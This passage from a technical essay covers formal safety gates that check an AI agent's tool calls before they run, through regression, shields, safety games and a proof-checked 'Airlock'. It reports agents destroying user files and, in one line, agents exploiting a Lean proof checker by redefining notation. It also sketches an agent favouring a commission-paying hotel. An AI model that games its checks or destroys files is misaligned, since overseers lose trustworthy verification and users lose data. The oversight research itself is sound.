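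Planning researchers already apply regression to constraints as well as goals. *Two Constraint Compilation Methods for Lifted Planning* (2025) describes an earlier system, TCORE, which uses regression to work out when an action may affect a constraint on the whole course of a plan. TCORE then translates the problem into one without such constraints, so that an ordinary planner can solve it. A gate does a similar calculation but uses the result to decide whether a call may run.

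### A payment with an uncertain fee

A file move, as described here, has only one possible outcome in each state. Now suppose an agent may spend at most 2,000 in total, and paying *m* costs *m* plus a fee of between 0 and 5 that the payment service sets. If the agent has spent *s* so far and the fee is *k*, its total after the payment is *s* + *m* + *k*. The constraint regresses to:

```
s + m + k ≤ 2000
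```

The gate knows *s* and *m* before the call but not *k*, so it has to decide what to do about the fee. Guaranteed safety requires the inequality to hold for every possible fee. A fee of 5 is the worst case, which gives *m* ≤ 1,995 − *s*. Possible safety requires it to hold for at least one fee, and a fee of 0 gives *m* ≤ 2,000 − *s*. With 900 already spent, the limits are 1,095 and 1,100:

| Payment | Total afterwards | Every outcome safe? | Some outcome safe? |
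|---|---|---|---|
| 1,095 | 1,995 to 2,000 | yes | yes |
| 1,098 | 1,998 to 2,003 | no | yes |
| 1,100 | 2,000 to 2,005 | no | yes, if there is no fee |
| 1,101 | 2,001 to 2,006 | no | no |

Dupin de Saint-Cyr, Herzig and colleagues (2024), in *Reasoning About Action and Change*, distinguish strong regression, which finds the states from which every outcome of an action meets a condition, from weak regression, which finds the states from which at least one outcome does. For example, a command to shut down a computer sometimes leaves it on. Weak regression of "the computer is off" includes the state in which it is on, because the command may work. Strong regression leaves that state out, because the command may fail. They note that weak regression is of little use for planning, since the plan might not reach its goal. It is also a poor basis for granting permission, since a call it allows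 might not end in a safe state.

The unsafe precondition is the negation of guaranteed safety, restricted to states in which the call can run. If *R*(*s*, *s′*) means that the call can take state *s* to state *s′*, and *C* is the safety constraint, then:

```
unsafe(s)  ≡  can_run(s) ∧ ¬∀s′ [ R(s, s′) → C(s′) ]
           ≡  ∃s′ [ R(s, s′) ∧ ¬C(s′) ]
```

The two lines are equivalent because a call has at least one possible outcome in every state where it can run, and none in any other state. The second line is the same test used for the payment request that timed out, where one possible bad outcome is enough to make a call unsafe. The payment with a fee is unsafe when *s* + *m* > 1,995 and the service's own conditions for paying are met.

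Suppose the service rejects any payment larger than the account balance. With 900 spent and a balance of 1,000, a payment of 1,100 fails and costs nothing, so it is not unsafe. The gate can let it through, and the agent will get an error. But if the bank has since added an overdraft, the payment will succeed and may break the budget. A cautious designer could ignore executability and refuse any payment where *s* + *m* > 1,995. The only additional calls this would refuse are ones that would have failed anyway.

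A call that can't run counts as guaranteed safe, because it has no outcomes and "every outcome is safe" is trivially true of it. This doesn't change which calls the gate refuses, but anyone who wants to show that a call will run and do no harm must also require at least one outcome, as *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) does. *ToolGate* (2026) defines a tool's weakest precondition by the existence of a satisfactory result, which amounts to guaranteed safety only if each call has a single possible result.

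Starting from the harm, as the four steps above do, can miss unsafe calls when an action has uncertain outcomes. Rintanen's rule for such actions regresses a condition through each outcome separately and joins the results with "and". Applied to the constraint, the rule finds the calls that are guaranteed to be safe. Applied to the harm, "the total exceeds 2,000", it finds only the payments that are certain to exceed the budget, which are those above 1,100 when 900 has been spent. A gate that refused only these would allow a payment of 1,098, which could still exceed the budget. To avoid this, the gate's designer can either join the results for the harm with "or" or regress the constraint and negate the final result. For a move, which has a single outcome, "and" and "or" give the same result. *Reasoning by Regression* examines the difficulties that nondeterministic actions cause for regression,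 using a variant of Dijkstra's weakest precondition that ignores runs that never finish.

The payments between 1,095 and 1,100 are good candidates for escalation, because a person may know what the service usually charges. The gate doesn't account for likelihood, so even if only one payment in a thousand carries a fee, guaranteeing safety means leaving room for the full 5. Dupin de Saint-Cyr and colleagues also describe actions with probabilities, such as a shutdown command that works nine times in ten, but they define strong regression only for the version without probabilities. A designer willing to accept a small chance of overspending would have to set a threshold and calculate the probability of a breach separately.

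The same distinction comes up when someone investigates a breach. *Reasoning about Actual Causes in Nondeterministic Domains* (Khan, Lespérance and Rostamigiv, 2024) extends regression to settings where the environment makes choices that the agent doesn't control and may not know about. It separates actions that certainly cause an outcome from those that possibly cause it.

### Logics for states that can lead to an error

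Research on program errors makes similar distinctions. The oldest approach, Hoare logic, concerns what every run of a program does. *Sufficient Incorrectness Logic* (Ascari, Bruni and colleagues, 2023) develops a logic for finding the starting states that can lead to an error. A statement in this logic consists of a set of starting states *P*, a program, and a set of final states *Q*, and it is valid if every state in *P* has at least one run that ends in *Q*. If *Q* is the set of error states, a valid statement shows that every state in *P* can lead to an error.

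In one of their examples, a program gives *x* an arbitrary value, then sets *z* to 42 if *x* is even and *y* is odd. The error is *z* = 42. If *y* is odd and *z* does not start at 42, some runs end in the error and others don't. Hoare logic can't identify such a starting state as a source of the error, because it requires every run to end in the error. Sufficient incorrectness logic can, because it requires only one. Likewise, a payment of 1,098 with 900 spent leads to harm in some runs but not others.

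The largest valid *P* is therefore the unsafe precondition. With 900 spent, it contains every payment above 1,095 that can run. Smaller sets are also valid, such as "payments above 5,000". A smaller set suits a programmer who wants a list of real bugs with no false alarms, but it is dangerous in a gate, because refusing only the calls in that set would let many harmful ones through. Ascari and colleagues present the logic as a generalisation of the backward analysis that security tools at Meta use to find faults for people to fix.

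Necessary preconditions, which Cousot and colleagues proposed in 2011, have a different weakness. They allow every starting state that has a good run, even if other runs from that state go wrong. This is reasonable for a function in a software library, where the aim is to avoid restricting callers needlessly. In the payment example, *m* ≤ 1,100 is a necessary precondition for staying within the budget, but a gate that used it as a rule would again allow the payment of 1,098.

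A gate must refuse in every state from which harm is possible, even if it also refuses in some harmless ones. Ascari and colleagues prove that requiring a set *P* to contain every starting state that can reach *Q* is equivalent to requiring, in Hoare logic, that no run from outside *P* ends in *Q*. Here, *Q* is the set of errors and *P* is the set of states in which the gate refuses. Existing tools for proving programs correct could therefore check a gate's rule by proving that no call it allows can end in an error.

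### Descriptions that are too broad or too narrow

All of this assumes the effect description is right. A call is unsafe if any of its listed outcomes breaks the constraint, so listing an outcome that never happens can only add refusals, and leaving out one that does happen can only remove them. A description with fees of up to 50 would lower the limit from 1,095 to 1,050, and the gate would refuse a safe payment of 1,080. A description with no fee would raise the limit to 1,100, and a payment of that size could bring the total to 2,005.

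An author who isn't sure whether an outcome can happen should therefore include it. But when many authors do this for many tools, false alarms become more common, and Ascari and colleagues note that professional programmers are sceptical of tools with a high rate of false alarms.

Harm can also be missed when an executability precondition is wrong, as in the published description of `move_file`, because the precondition removes every outcome of the call in the states it rules out.

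The constraint can also be incomplete. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026), a study of checks that run just before an agent's change takes effect, gives an example where the agent sees that validation has passed, that the promotion has not yet happened and that policy allows it. The safety condition requires these three things and intact integrity, which the agent's snapshot doesn't show. If someone built the condition only from what the agent can see, they would leave integrity out, and the check would approve a change to something corrupted.

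King and colleagues asked language models to write weakest preconditions for small Java programs that work on arrays, then tested the preconditions with fuzzing, which runs a program on large numbers of semi-random inputs. In one round they searched for inputs that satisfy the precondition but make the program fail, which would mean it is too permissive, and in another for inputs that violate it although the program succeeds, which would mean it is too strict. They gave any such inputs back to the model and had it try again.

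In the worked example, the program copies and sorts an array. OpenAI's GPT-4o first proposed a condition on the lengths of three arrays. After fuzzing found a failure, the model added a requirement that the first array already be in order. The next round found that an unnecessary requirement on the third array was excluding good inputs. The model removed it but also dropped the correct requirement about order, which it restored after another round of testing. Passing the tests shows only that a condition is probably right, because fuzzing doesn't try every input.

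A developer could test a gate's condition in a similar way by running calls in a sandbox, an isolated copy of the environment. If the gate allows a call that breaks the constraint, the condition has an omission. If the gate refuses a call that runs harmlessly in the sandbox, that is weaker evidence of a mistake, because many tools, unlike King and colleagues' programs, can behave differently on the same input. For example, refusing a payment of 1,098 would look needless if the sandbox run happened to carry no fee, but the refusal would be correct because the same payment could carry a fee that breaks the constraint.

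### Why the formulas grow

The derived condition for a file move is short because only one of the move's effects can destroy a file. A tool with many conditional effects has a longer condition, since each effect that can destroy a fact adds a part to the preservation precondition. Penberthy and Weld describe the resulting expressions as often unwieldy. McDermott's earlier planner shortened them with heuristic rules, but this made it miss some plans and behave oddly on some simple tasks. UCPOP instead builds only the parts it needs as it goes. That works for a planner because it can pick one way to reach its goal, but a gate has to rule out every way of causing the harm.

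Regressing through a sequence of calls makes the problem much worse. Suppose a tool switches a document between public and private, but only if a flag is set. The document is public afterwards if it was public and the flag was off, or if it was private and the flag was on, so the replacement for `public` contains `public` twice. With ten such calls, each with its own flag, plain substitution produces a formula that contains `public` 1,024 times. *Towards Bridging the Gap between High-Level Reasoning and Execution on Robots* (2024) notes this exponential growth as a general risk of regression.

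Part of the growth comes from repeating the same subformula. Rintanen avoids this by storing the formula as a circuit, in which each subformula appears once and other parts point to it. The circuit's size then grows at most polynomially with the number of steps, and for plain STRIPS actions it stays below a fixed limit. Even a compact circuit can be hard to read, and checking whether any state satisfies it can still take a long time.

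*Logic, Probability and Action* (2020) reports another answer for robots and other long-running agents. The agent keeps its picture of the current state up to date, so it doesn't have to regress every question to the distant starting state. A gate that looks up the current state before each decision works in much the same way. It only has to regress the safety constraint through the proposed call, and it can quickly evaluate the result on a single known state.

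## Harm that takes several calls

A gate that regresses the safety constraint through each proposed call catches harm that the call does by itself. Some harm takes two or more calls, none of which is dangerous in the state where the agent begins. Suppose no file named `summary.txt` exists. Moving either `notes.txt` or `draft.txt` to `summary.txt` then destroys nothing. But if the agent moves `notes.txt` there and then `draft.txt`, the second move overwrites the notes.

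### Regressing through two moves

To regress through a sequence, one starts with the last call. The condition found for the state before that call becomes the condition that must hold after the call before it, and so on back to the beginning. Here the sequence is `move(b, d)` followed by `move(a, d)`, where *a* and *b* are different files. The previous section derived the condition under which the second call destroys a file:

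```
intact(a) ∧ ∃f [ intact(f) ∧ f ≠ a ∧ named(f, d) ∧ ¬dir(d) ]
```

The next step is to replace each fact that `move(b, d)` can change. Moving a file never changes which names are directories, so `¬dir(d)` stays. If *d* is not a directory, *b* takes the name *d* and any other file loses it, so after the first call `named(f, d)` is true only of *b*. This removes the "there exists", because *b* is the only candidate for *f*. File *a* survives the first call unless it already had the name *d*. The result is:

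```
intact(a) ∧ ¬named(a, d) ∧ intact(b) ∧ a ≠ b ∧ ¬dir(d)
```

The condition no longer requires a file named *d* to exist at the start, because the first call puts one there. If *a* is already named *d*, the first move destroys it and the second can't run, so a file is still lost. So moving two existing files to the same *d* always destroys a file unless *d* is a directory.

The first move is still safe, because the agent can stop after it. A gate that checks the state before every call will allow the first move and block the second, since `summary.txt` exists by then. The two-call condition matters when the gate must check both calls before either runs. This happens when a single shell command loops over a whole folder, when an agent sends several calls in parallel, or when a system such as Soteria (covered later) checks an entire plan before it starts.

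### Two reported losses

In July 2025 a product manager, Anuraag Gupta, reported that Google's coding agent Gemini CLI had destroyed files in a test folder. According to the AI Incident Database's *Google Gemini CLI Reportedly Deletes User Files After Misinterpreting Command Sequence*, a command to create a directory failed, the agent carried on as if the directory existed, and its moves overwrote all but one file. Gupta's explanation, reported in WinBuzzer's *Google’s Gemini CLI Deletes User Files, Confesses “Catastrophic” Failure* (2025), is that the Windows `move` command renames a file when the destination doesn't exist, so each file took the same name and replaced the one before it. If he is right, this was the two-move pattern repeated for a whole folder.

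The command summary tldr's *move* confirms the renaming, but the rest of the explanation is doubtful. Microsoft documents that `move` asks before overwriting a file unless it runs from a batch script. In a Hacker News thread copied on the site frontpage, one commenter objects that `move` aborts when given many files and a single file as the target. Another points out that the command output shows no file with the target name. A third quotes Gupta's note that the analysis was written with AI help and that he knew almost nothing about how the Windows tool works. The files seem to have disappeared, but the cause is unsettled.

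*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) studies 290 public reports of agents misusing files, including a simpler case in which two calls together caused the harm. Anthropic's agent Cowork copied a set of files and then deleted the originals. The files were iCloud stubs, empty placeholders for documents stored online, so the copies were empty too, and the user lost 110 legal documents. Copying did no harm, and the deletion would have done none if the copies had been complete. If the copy's effect had been described only as "a copy now exists", a gate relying on that description would have allowed the deletion. The description has to specify whether the contents were copied or only a file with the right name was created.

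Zhong and colleagues propose delaying the point at which such losses become final. Their filesystem, YoloFS, holds an agent's changes in a staging area until the user commits them, so the user can review the combined result of many calls. They tested it on 11 tasks with hidden side effects. In 8 of these, the agents noticed the damage and undid it. In the other 3, the changes stayed in staging, where the user could still reject them. Staging works for files, but it can't undo the disclosure of a password.

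### When checking each call is not enough

Checking one call at a time is enough if doing nothing is always safe, because the gate can refuse every harmful call and leave the state as it was. This is true of files on a disk that only the agent uses. Many other things keep changing after the agent stops, including subscriptions, scheduled jobs and anything that other people can edit.

Suppose an agent may spend at most 500 in total and can rent a server for 100 a night. Cancelling takes a day's notice, so an agent that cancels today still pays for tonight and tomorrow night. With 350 already spent, renting the server passes the one-call check, because tonight's charge brings the total to only 450. By the next morning, the agent can't avoid exceeding the limit, because even if it cancels immediately, two more charges will bring the total to 650. The gate can't block those charges because they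 arrive without any call.

To prevent this, the gate's designer has to find the states from which a breach can no longer be avoided. The computation starts with the states that already break the constraint. It then adds every state in which each action open to the agent, including doing nothing, could lead to a state already in the set. It repeats this until a round adds nothing:

```
U₀    =  { s : ¬C(s) }
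Uᵢ₊₁  =  Uᵢ ∪ { s : every action that can run in s
                    has some outcome in Uᵢ }
```

For the server, a state consists of the total spent by the morning and whether the server is running. The table gives the totals that are in the unsafe set after each round:

| Round | Server stopped | Notice given, one charge to come | Server running |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | over 500 | over 500 | over 500 |
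| 1 | over 500 | over 400 | over 400 |
| 2 | over 500 | over 400 | over 300 |
| 3 | no change | no change | no change |

In round 2, an agent with a running server and 350 spent can cancel, but the next morning it will have spent 450 with one charge to come, a state already marked unsafe in round 1. In round 3, an agent with 300 spent can cancel and finish at exactly 500, so the set of unsafe states stops growing. The gate should therefore allow a new rental only if the agent has spent at most 200, whereas the one-call check would allow it up to 400.

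Mathematicians call the final set a fixed point, because another round leaves it unchanged. If there are finitely many states, the computation must reach one, since every earlier round adds at least one state. The states outside *U* form the largest set in which the agent can stay safe indefinitely. Each of them satisfies the constraint and has at least one action whose every outcome is also in the set. No larger set has this property, because it would have to include states from *U*, and the first of those added to *U* would have had an action that kept it out.

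This computation assumes that the agent will take the safe action when only one is left. With 300 spent and the server running, the agent has to cancel today, but a gate that can only refuse calls can't make it cancel. The computation for such a gate therefore has to allow for the agent doing nothing. In that case the charges would eventually exceed any cap, so the gate would have to refuse every rental. Alternatively, the gate could cancel the server itself, which Ray's definition of a gate permits.

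### Classical shields

The same computation is standard in the theory of safety games, which *Towards Responsible AI* (Cano Córdoba, 2025) sets out. An agent and its environment take turns, and the agent wins if the game never leaves a given set of safe states. The theory treats the environment as an adversary, so a possible bad outcome counts as much as a certain one. The winning region is the largest set of states from which the agent can stay safe. A gate that allows exactly the actions that keep the game in this region is maximally permissive, meaning it allows every action that any safe rule would allow. The gate needs only the current state, not the trace. Computing it takes time proportional to the number of states times the number of actions.

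*Shield Synthesis* (Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues, 2015) used such games to build shields, at first for hardware. A shield is attached to a circuit's output and monitors both its inputs and outputs. If an output would break one of the stated properties, the shield corrects it immediately, "but only if necessary and as little as possible", in the paper's words. One correction can leave the circuit and the shield out of sync, so more corrections are needed. A *k*-stabilizing shield limits this to *k* steps, and Könighofer, Alshiekh and colleagues later developed the idea of returning control to the system as soon as possible. The method doesn't require a model of the circuit's internal design. Bloem and colleagues expected it to scale because even a complex system tends to have only a few critical properties, which are fairly easy to specify.

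Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, applied shields to programs that learn by trial and error. An algorithm builds the shield from a simplified model of the environment and a specification in temporal logic, a notation for conditions on sequences of states. The shield keeps the learner from violating the specification during training and afterwards. In every experiment the shielded learners did at least as well as the unshielded ones, and in most they learned better.

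*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* reports that the main downside of its approach is that somebody has to supply an approximate model of which actions are unsafe, and when. A circuit's shield can often do without this model because the properties it enforces concern signals that the shield itself reads and writes. An agent's tools act on files, accounts and databases outside the gate, so the gate needs effect descriptions to predict what a call will do to them. Even then, the guarantee applies to the model, and Cano Córdoba warns that the guarantee is only as good as the model's fit to the real world.

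### Dead ends

*When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) describes an agent that books a trip on a budget of 1,500 euros. To save time, it books a 900-euro flight and a 700-euro hotel in parallel. Both bookings succeed, for a total of 1,600 euros. The agent cancels the hotel, but the flight is non-refundable. A gate that added each payment to the money already spent and checked the total against the budget would have approved both, because nothing had been spent when it checked. The gate can avoid this by counting each payment as spent as soon as it approves it.

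Now suppose the agent books the flight first and the hotel second. After the flight, 600 euros remain, and the gate correctly blocks a 700-euro hotel. Spending is within budget and will stay there if the agent stops, so the state is not unsafe. But if no cheaper hotel is available, the traveller has paid for a flight and has nowhere to stay. This is a dead end, a state in which the agent can keep to the safety constraint but can no longer finish the task.

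Another backward computation finds the dead ends. It starts with the set of states in which the agent has booked both parts for at most 1,500 euros. Each round adds the safe states from which some action is certain to lead into the set. When the set stops growing, any safe state outside it is a dead end, at least for an agent that needs to be certain of finishing. With only these two offers, the trip is impossible from the start because it costs 1,600 euros, and the agent should report this before it spends anything. If a 750-euro flight is also on sale, the trip is possible for 1,450 euros, and the call that buys the 900-euro flight creates the dead end.

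It isn't clear that a gate should refuse the expensive flight. The budget applies whatever the agent is doing, but whether a purchase leads to a dead end depends on the task, which the user has usually described only in ordinary language. The traveller may be able to stay with a friend, or may prefer to raise the budget. Escalating the call to a person seems better than blocking it, since a person can settle such questions quickly. Better tools would also help. Trofimov and Novikov list price quotes and holds that expire among the remedies for effects that come too early. An agent that could hold the flight for an hour could price the hotel before paying for anything.

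### A planner that checked for harm

A planner can avoid many dead ends because it works out the whole sequence before it acts. Daniel Weld and Oren Etzioni added checks for harm to planning in their 1994 paper *The First Law of Robotics*, named after Isaac Asimov's fictional rule that a robot may not injure a human being. They used UCPOP, the planner from the briefcase example, and many of their examples involve a software agent that manages files.

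They introduced two kinds of constraint. Under `dont-disturb(C)`, whatever satisfies condition *C* at the start must still satisfy it after every step. One of their examples is the rule about tape backups that the PDDL manual later used. Under `restore(C)`, the condition has to hold again only when the plan ends, so the agent may open a drawer as long as it closes it afterwards. If *w*₀ is the initial state and *w*ₙ the final one, the definitions for any object *x* are:

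```
dont-disturb(C):  if C(x) holds in w₀, it holds in w₁, w₂, …, wₙ
restore(C):       if C(x) holds in w₀, it holds in wₙ
```

Old violations don't count against the agent, as in the PDDL manual. The manual's safety constraints behave like `restore` because they apply only at the end of a plan.

When the planner considers an action, it works out the conditions under which the action's effects would violate each `dont-disturb` constraint. It can then add steps that make those conditions false, such as backing up a file before deleting it. If that fails, it looks for a different action, and if no safe plan exists, it doesn't carry out the task.

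A gate can enforce `dont-disturb` one call at a time, provided it has a record of what was true at the start of the session. It can't enforce `restore` just by refusing calls, because a refusal can't undo an earlier change, such as a drawer the agent left open. The gate would need to detect when the task is over, and then either prompt the agent to undo the change or undo it itself.

Weld and Etzioni assumed that the agent knows the full initial state, that every action has a predictable result, and that nobody else changes anything. The game computation doesn't need the last two assumptions, because it allows for actions with several possible outcomes and for moves by the environment. It still requires that the agent can see the current state.

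### How hard the general problem is

Checking whether any sequence of calls can cause a given harm is a planning problem with that harm as the goal. Tom Bylander showed in *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning* (1994) that deciding whether a plan exists is PSPACE-complete. It is therefore among the hardest problems solvable with a reasonable amount of memory, and every known method can take exponential time. The problem remains PSPACE-complete even if each action has only two preconditions and two effects.

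The game computation grows only in proportion to the number of states and actions, but each additional yes-or-no fact doubles the number of states, so 50 facts give more than a quadrillion. The method is practical for a server with three possible conditions and a running total, but not for a state that records every file on a laptop.

The problem becomes easy if actions only add facts and their preconditions only require facts to be true. A program can then keep adding whatever the actions make possible until nothing new appears, which takes at most one round per fact. Information leaks nearly fit this case, because someone who has read a document can't unread it. Planners also approximate other problems this way, by ignoring the facts that actions delete. If a harm is unreachable in this approximation, it is also unreachable in the full model, provided that the harm and all preconditions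 only require facts to be true. A harm that the approximation can reach may be a false alarm.

All this assumes a fixed set of objects, but real tools create files, accounts, access tokens and sharing links. Michael Harrison, Walter Ruzzo and Jeffrey Ullman studied such systems in *Protection in Operating Systems* (1976). They represented permissions as a table with a row for each user or program, a column for each object, and a set of rights in each cell. A command checks whether certain rights are present and, if so, adds or removes rights, rows or columns. Their safety question is whether some sequence of commands can put a given right into a cell that lacked it.

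They proved that this question is undecidable in general, so no program can answer it correctly for every system. The proof uses the table to imitate the tape of a Turing machine, a simple model of a general-purpose computer, in such a way that the right leaks exactly when the machine halts. No program can decide in general whether a machine halts, so none can decide whether the right leaks. Some restrictions make the question decidable again:

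| Restriction on the commands | Can a program always decide? |
|---|---|
| None | no |
| Each command makes only one change to the table | yes |
| No command creates users or objects | yes, but the problem is PSPACE-complete |
| No command removes anything | no |
| No command removes anything, and each checks at most one right | yes |

The last two rows come from Harrison and Ruzzo's *Monotonic Protection Systems* (1978). Allowing only one change per command is too restrictive for most purposes, because even creating a file and making someone its owner takes two changes. For an agent, the simplest restriction is probably to limit how many objects it may create, which makes the number of possible tables finite.

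Undecidability rules out a method that works for every system, but a particular system may still be easy to prove safe. One way is to find an invariant that is true now, implies the safety constraint and stays true after every permitted call. Checking the invariant takes one regression per tool, however many calls the agent makes.

In the Railway case, a suitable invariant would have been that the agent holds no token with power over production. A tool that creates tokens preserves this invariant if a new token never has more rights than the one used to create it, while a tool that reads files preserves it only if the file contains no token with power over production. Regressing the invariant through the file-reading tool would have produced the condition on files, which would have been a reason to check the user's machine for such tokens before the agent started work.

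## Deciding a call when the state is only partly known

A gate can have a correct unsafe precondition and still be unable to evaluate it. Whether a payment is safe depends on how much the agent has already spent, but the gate has only the bank's reported figure, which may omit recent charges. In the earlier example, the agent had a budget of 2,000, had spent 900 and paid a fee of up to 5 on each payment, so the largest safe payment was 1,095. If up to 100 in further charges may be pending, the true total spent is between 900 and 1,000. The payment has to be safe for every total in that range, so the gate must use 1,000, which lowers the limit to 995.

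A gate's or agent's view is the part of the state it can observe. Many states can produce the same view, and a call is acceptable only if it is safe from all of them. The same rule applied to the fee, but nobody can look up the fee before paying, whereas the pending charges already exist and the bank may list them. A payment of 1,050 fails the check at first. If the bank then reports that exactly 30 is pending, the limit rises to 1,065 and the payment passes. So when a call is unsafe in only some of the states that fit the view, it makes sense to take another reading or ask a person before refusing.

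A reading can also be out of date by the time the call runs, because other people and programs change the state. For example, a gate might allow a move to `report.txt` because no file has that name, but a build script might create one before the move runs, and the move would then destroy it. Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use failure. One remedy is to allow only calls that would be safe no matter which possible changes happen in the meantime. Another is to repeat the check at the instant the call takes effect. The first remedy refuses more calls, but the second works only if the tool supports it.

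### A proof for every call

*Proof-Carrying Contracts* develops the worst-case approach in full. The agent runs inside a sandbox called the Airlock, which holds the credentials and documents and is the agent's only route to its tools. Each tool has a transition model, a relation `D(i, s, s′)` that holds if a call with input *i*, started in state *s*, may pass through state *s′*. This relation is an effect description that also covers states in the middle of a call, such as a half-finished file move, and what other parties may do while the call runs, such as a hotel cancelling a room.

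The people who sign the contract agree on a constraint `C` and on a function `View`, which gives the part of the state that the agent can see. From these and the tool's model, the Airlock works out what has to be true before a call may run, which is the call's obligation. For states in which the contract is running, it comes to:

```
admissible(i, s)  ≡  ∃s′ D(i, s, s′)  ∧  ∀s′ [ D(i, s, s′) → C(s′) ]

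obligation(i, v)  ≡  ∀s [ View(s) = v ∧ C(s) → admissible(i, s) ]
```

The top line is the weakest precondition of the call. The bottom line requires that precondition to hold in every state that fits the view *v* and satisfies the constraint. The Airlock can assume the constraint holds beforehand because every earlier step preserved it. In the payment example, the states that fit the view are the totals from 900 to 1,000, and the obligation reduces to *m* ≤ 995.

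The part beginning with ∃ makes the Airlock refuse any call that the model doesn't cover. A model can list no outcomes for a starting state even though the real tool would still run in it. Without this requirement, the Airlock would then approve a call about which it has no information.

This rule protects against missing outcomes in a model but not against false ones. For example, the description of MCP's `move_file` tool wrongly implies that it can't overwrite a file. If the model lists no outcome for a move onto an existing file, the Airlock refuses the move. But if the model's author trusted the description, they might list an outcome in which the move fails and nothing changes. Because that would be the call's only listed outcome and it looks safe, the Airlock would let the agent overwrite the file.

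Contract authors can also leave gaps on purpose. For example, the tool that pays the agent for its work has a model only for states where the job is done, so the agent can't prove the obligation before then.

### Changes while a proof is checked

Writing and checking a proof takes time, during which the Airlock keeps running a control step that reads the state and then waits, corrects something or ends the contract. Each request specifies the view it relies on and a number *n* of control steps, and the proof must cover every state that up to *n* steps could lead to. If a subscription can add up to 10 in charges per step, a proof with *n* = 3 must allow for another 30 in charges before the payment starts, which lowers the limit from 995 to 965. If checking takes longer than three steps, the request expires and the agent has to start again from a newer view. A larger *n* gives the agent more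 time but rules out more payments.

The control step also deals with harm that arrives without any call, like the nightly charges for the rented server. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* gives the example of cloud jobs with a bill *b*, a charging rate of at most *r* and a shutdown time of up to *h*. The constraint reserves enough money to stop them:

```
b + r·h ≤ budget
```

With a budget of 500, a rate of 10 an hour and two hours to shut down, the bill must stay at or below 480 while the jobs run. A control step that waits an hour at a time can wait again only if the bill is at most 470. Once the bill exceeds 470, it stops the jobs. Because the control step can always keep to the constraint from here, checking one agent call at a time is enough. But somebody had to include the shutdown reserve of 20 in the constraint, which amounts to doing the backward computation for the rented server by hand.

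The agent supplies the proof, or gets a separate program to find it. The Airlock checks it with Lean, a language in which a computer can verify every step of a mathematical argument. Checking a proof is usually easy even if finding it takes a long search, so most of the work falls to the agent's side, which nobody has to trust. The Airlock must write the statement to be proved, because an agent that wrote it might redefine the notation so that the statement reduced to "true". Agents have already exploited a Lean submission system in this way. An accepted proof is valid for only one call, and the agent can't make any other call between the view and the call it proved safe.

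This is more flexible than fixed rules. With 2,000 euros for three hotel nights, a limit of 600 a night is safe, but it forbids one night at 900 and two at 500, which would total 1,900. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* includes a theorem that no safe rule using the same models and view can allow a call whose obligation is false. For a budget, an ordinary gate could check the same inequality itself, without a proof. Proofs become worthwhile when no program can decide the condition in every case, because any safe rule that a program can always evaluate must then refuse some calls that an agent could have proved safe.

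### The travel contract

In the main example, a family hires a travel agency's agent to arrange a three-night trip and a visa. The agent must never have committed more than 2,000 euros including fees, disclosed the passport to anyone but the consulate, or booked a hotel without a recorded rating of at least 7 out of 10. The ratings come from an "expert", a language model with a prompt that both sides fix when they sign. The Airlock holds the passport and a 300-euro payment for the agency, which is separate from the travel budget.

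The agency's agent first tries to book the Hotel Belvedere at 260 euros because the hotel pays a commission. The hotel has no rating, so the obligation is false and no proof can pass. The agent requests a rating and gets a 5. Asking again returns the same 5 because the Airlock reuses recorded verdicts. The agent then has the Hotel Aurora rated, gets an 8, and books a night for 900 euros. Later, someone claiming to be from the visa office emails to ask that the passport be sent to a different address. The Airlock blocks the agent's attempt to send it because the recipient isn't the consulate.

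The Airlock checks only what each call could do, so it does not need to detect the commission or recognise the email as an attack. It handles the agency's fee the same way. The agent's first attempt to collect the fee fails because the visa is still pending. After the consulate grants the visa and the bookings are complete, the agent proves the goal and the Airlock releases the 300 euros without asking the family. If the consulate refuses the visa or 30 days pass, the Airlock refunds the family.

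The expert is the weakest part of this arrangement. A hotel could write its description to get a good rating from a language model, and every later proof would assume that rating was correct.

### What Lean has checked and what nobody has measured

The central theorem of *Proof-Carrying Contracts* is that the constraint holds at every instant from the start of the contract until it closes, whatever requests and proofs the agent sends. The theorem's assumptions concern only the checker, the Airlock, the tools and the contract, so it still holds if the agent is hostile or controlled by someone else. The Lean 4 definitions and proofs are available with the code.

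The theorem doesn't guarantee that the agent will get anything done, since a gate that rejected every call would also satisfy it. Proofs of some true obligations may not be found before the request expires, and no general procedure can decide every obligation. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* reports no field trial and doesn't measure how long proofs take to find or what resources they use. It leaves these to a future evaluation, which would also have to measure how much useful work the agent completes. The travel session is an illustration with schematic proofs.

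Writing the models and showing that they are right will probably take more work than proof search. Checking a budget needs only arithmetic, which existing automation can handle, and a tool's author can prove reusable facts about the tool once, such as the most that one payment can cost.

### From compliant records to a safe world

What Lean checks is a claim about records. To get from there to a claim about money, documents and hotel rooms, the argument needs three premises about the system that an agent actually uses:

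1. **Coverage.** A tool's model includes every state that a call can really produce.
2. **Fidelity.** The records remain a valid description of the world.
3. **Adequacy.** Whenever valid records satisfy the constraint, the world is safe in the sense that the parties intended.

If all three hold, and the checker and the Airlock work as specified, the world stays safe. But any premise can be false even when every proof is valid.

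Coverage fails if the payment service charges a fee of 7 when the model allows for 5. It also fails if the agent can act outside the Airlock. For example, an agent with an unrestricted shell could delete a protected file while an unrelated call was running. To account for this, the model of every call would have to include the possible deletion, and then no call could ever pass. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* therefore isolates the agent from everything except its listed tools, so that a model has to cover only the tool, the services behind it and other parties. This isolation is hard to achieve for coding agents, which rely heavily on the shell. Coverage is most believable for small tools whose code the operator controls. For a remote service, the operator has to rely on its specification, on testing and on the provider's assurances.

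A record's fidelity depends on exactly what it states. "The service confirmed this booking on Monday" stays true whatever happens later, while "The traveller has a room" becomes false if the hotel cancels. Narrower statements are easier to keep true but support fewer conclusions. An agent that has to prove the traveller has a room therefore needs more than Monday's confirmation, even if it is digitally signed, because a signature shows who sent the confirmation but can't show that the hotel will honour it.

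Payments show how a careful design can make fidelity easier. The Airlock gives each payment instruction a spending limit and records that limit before sending the instruction to the provider. For every instruction, this keeps two inequalities true:

```
amount charged  ≤  limit issued  ≤  limit recorded
```

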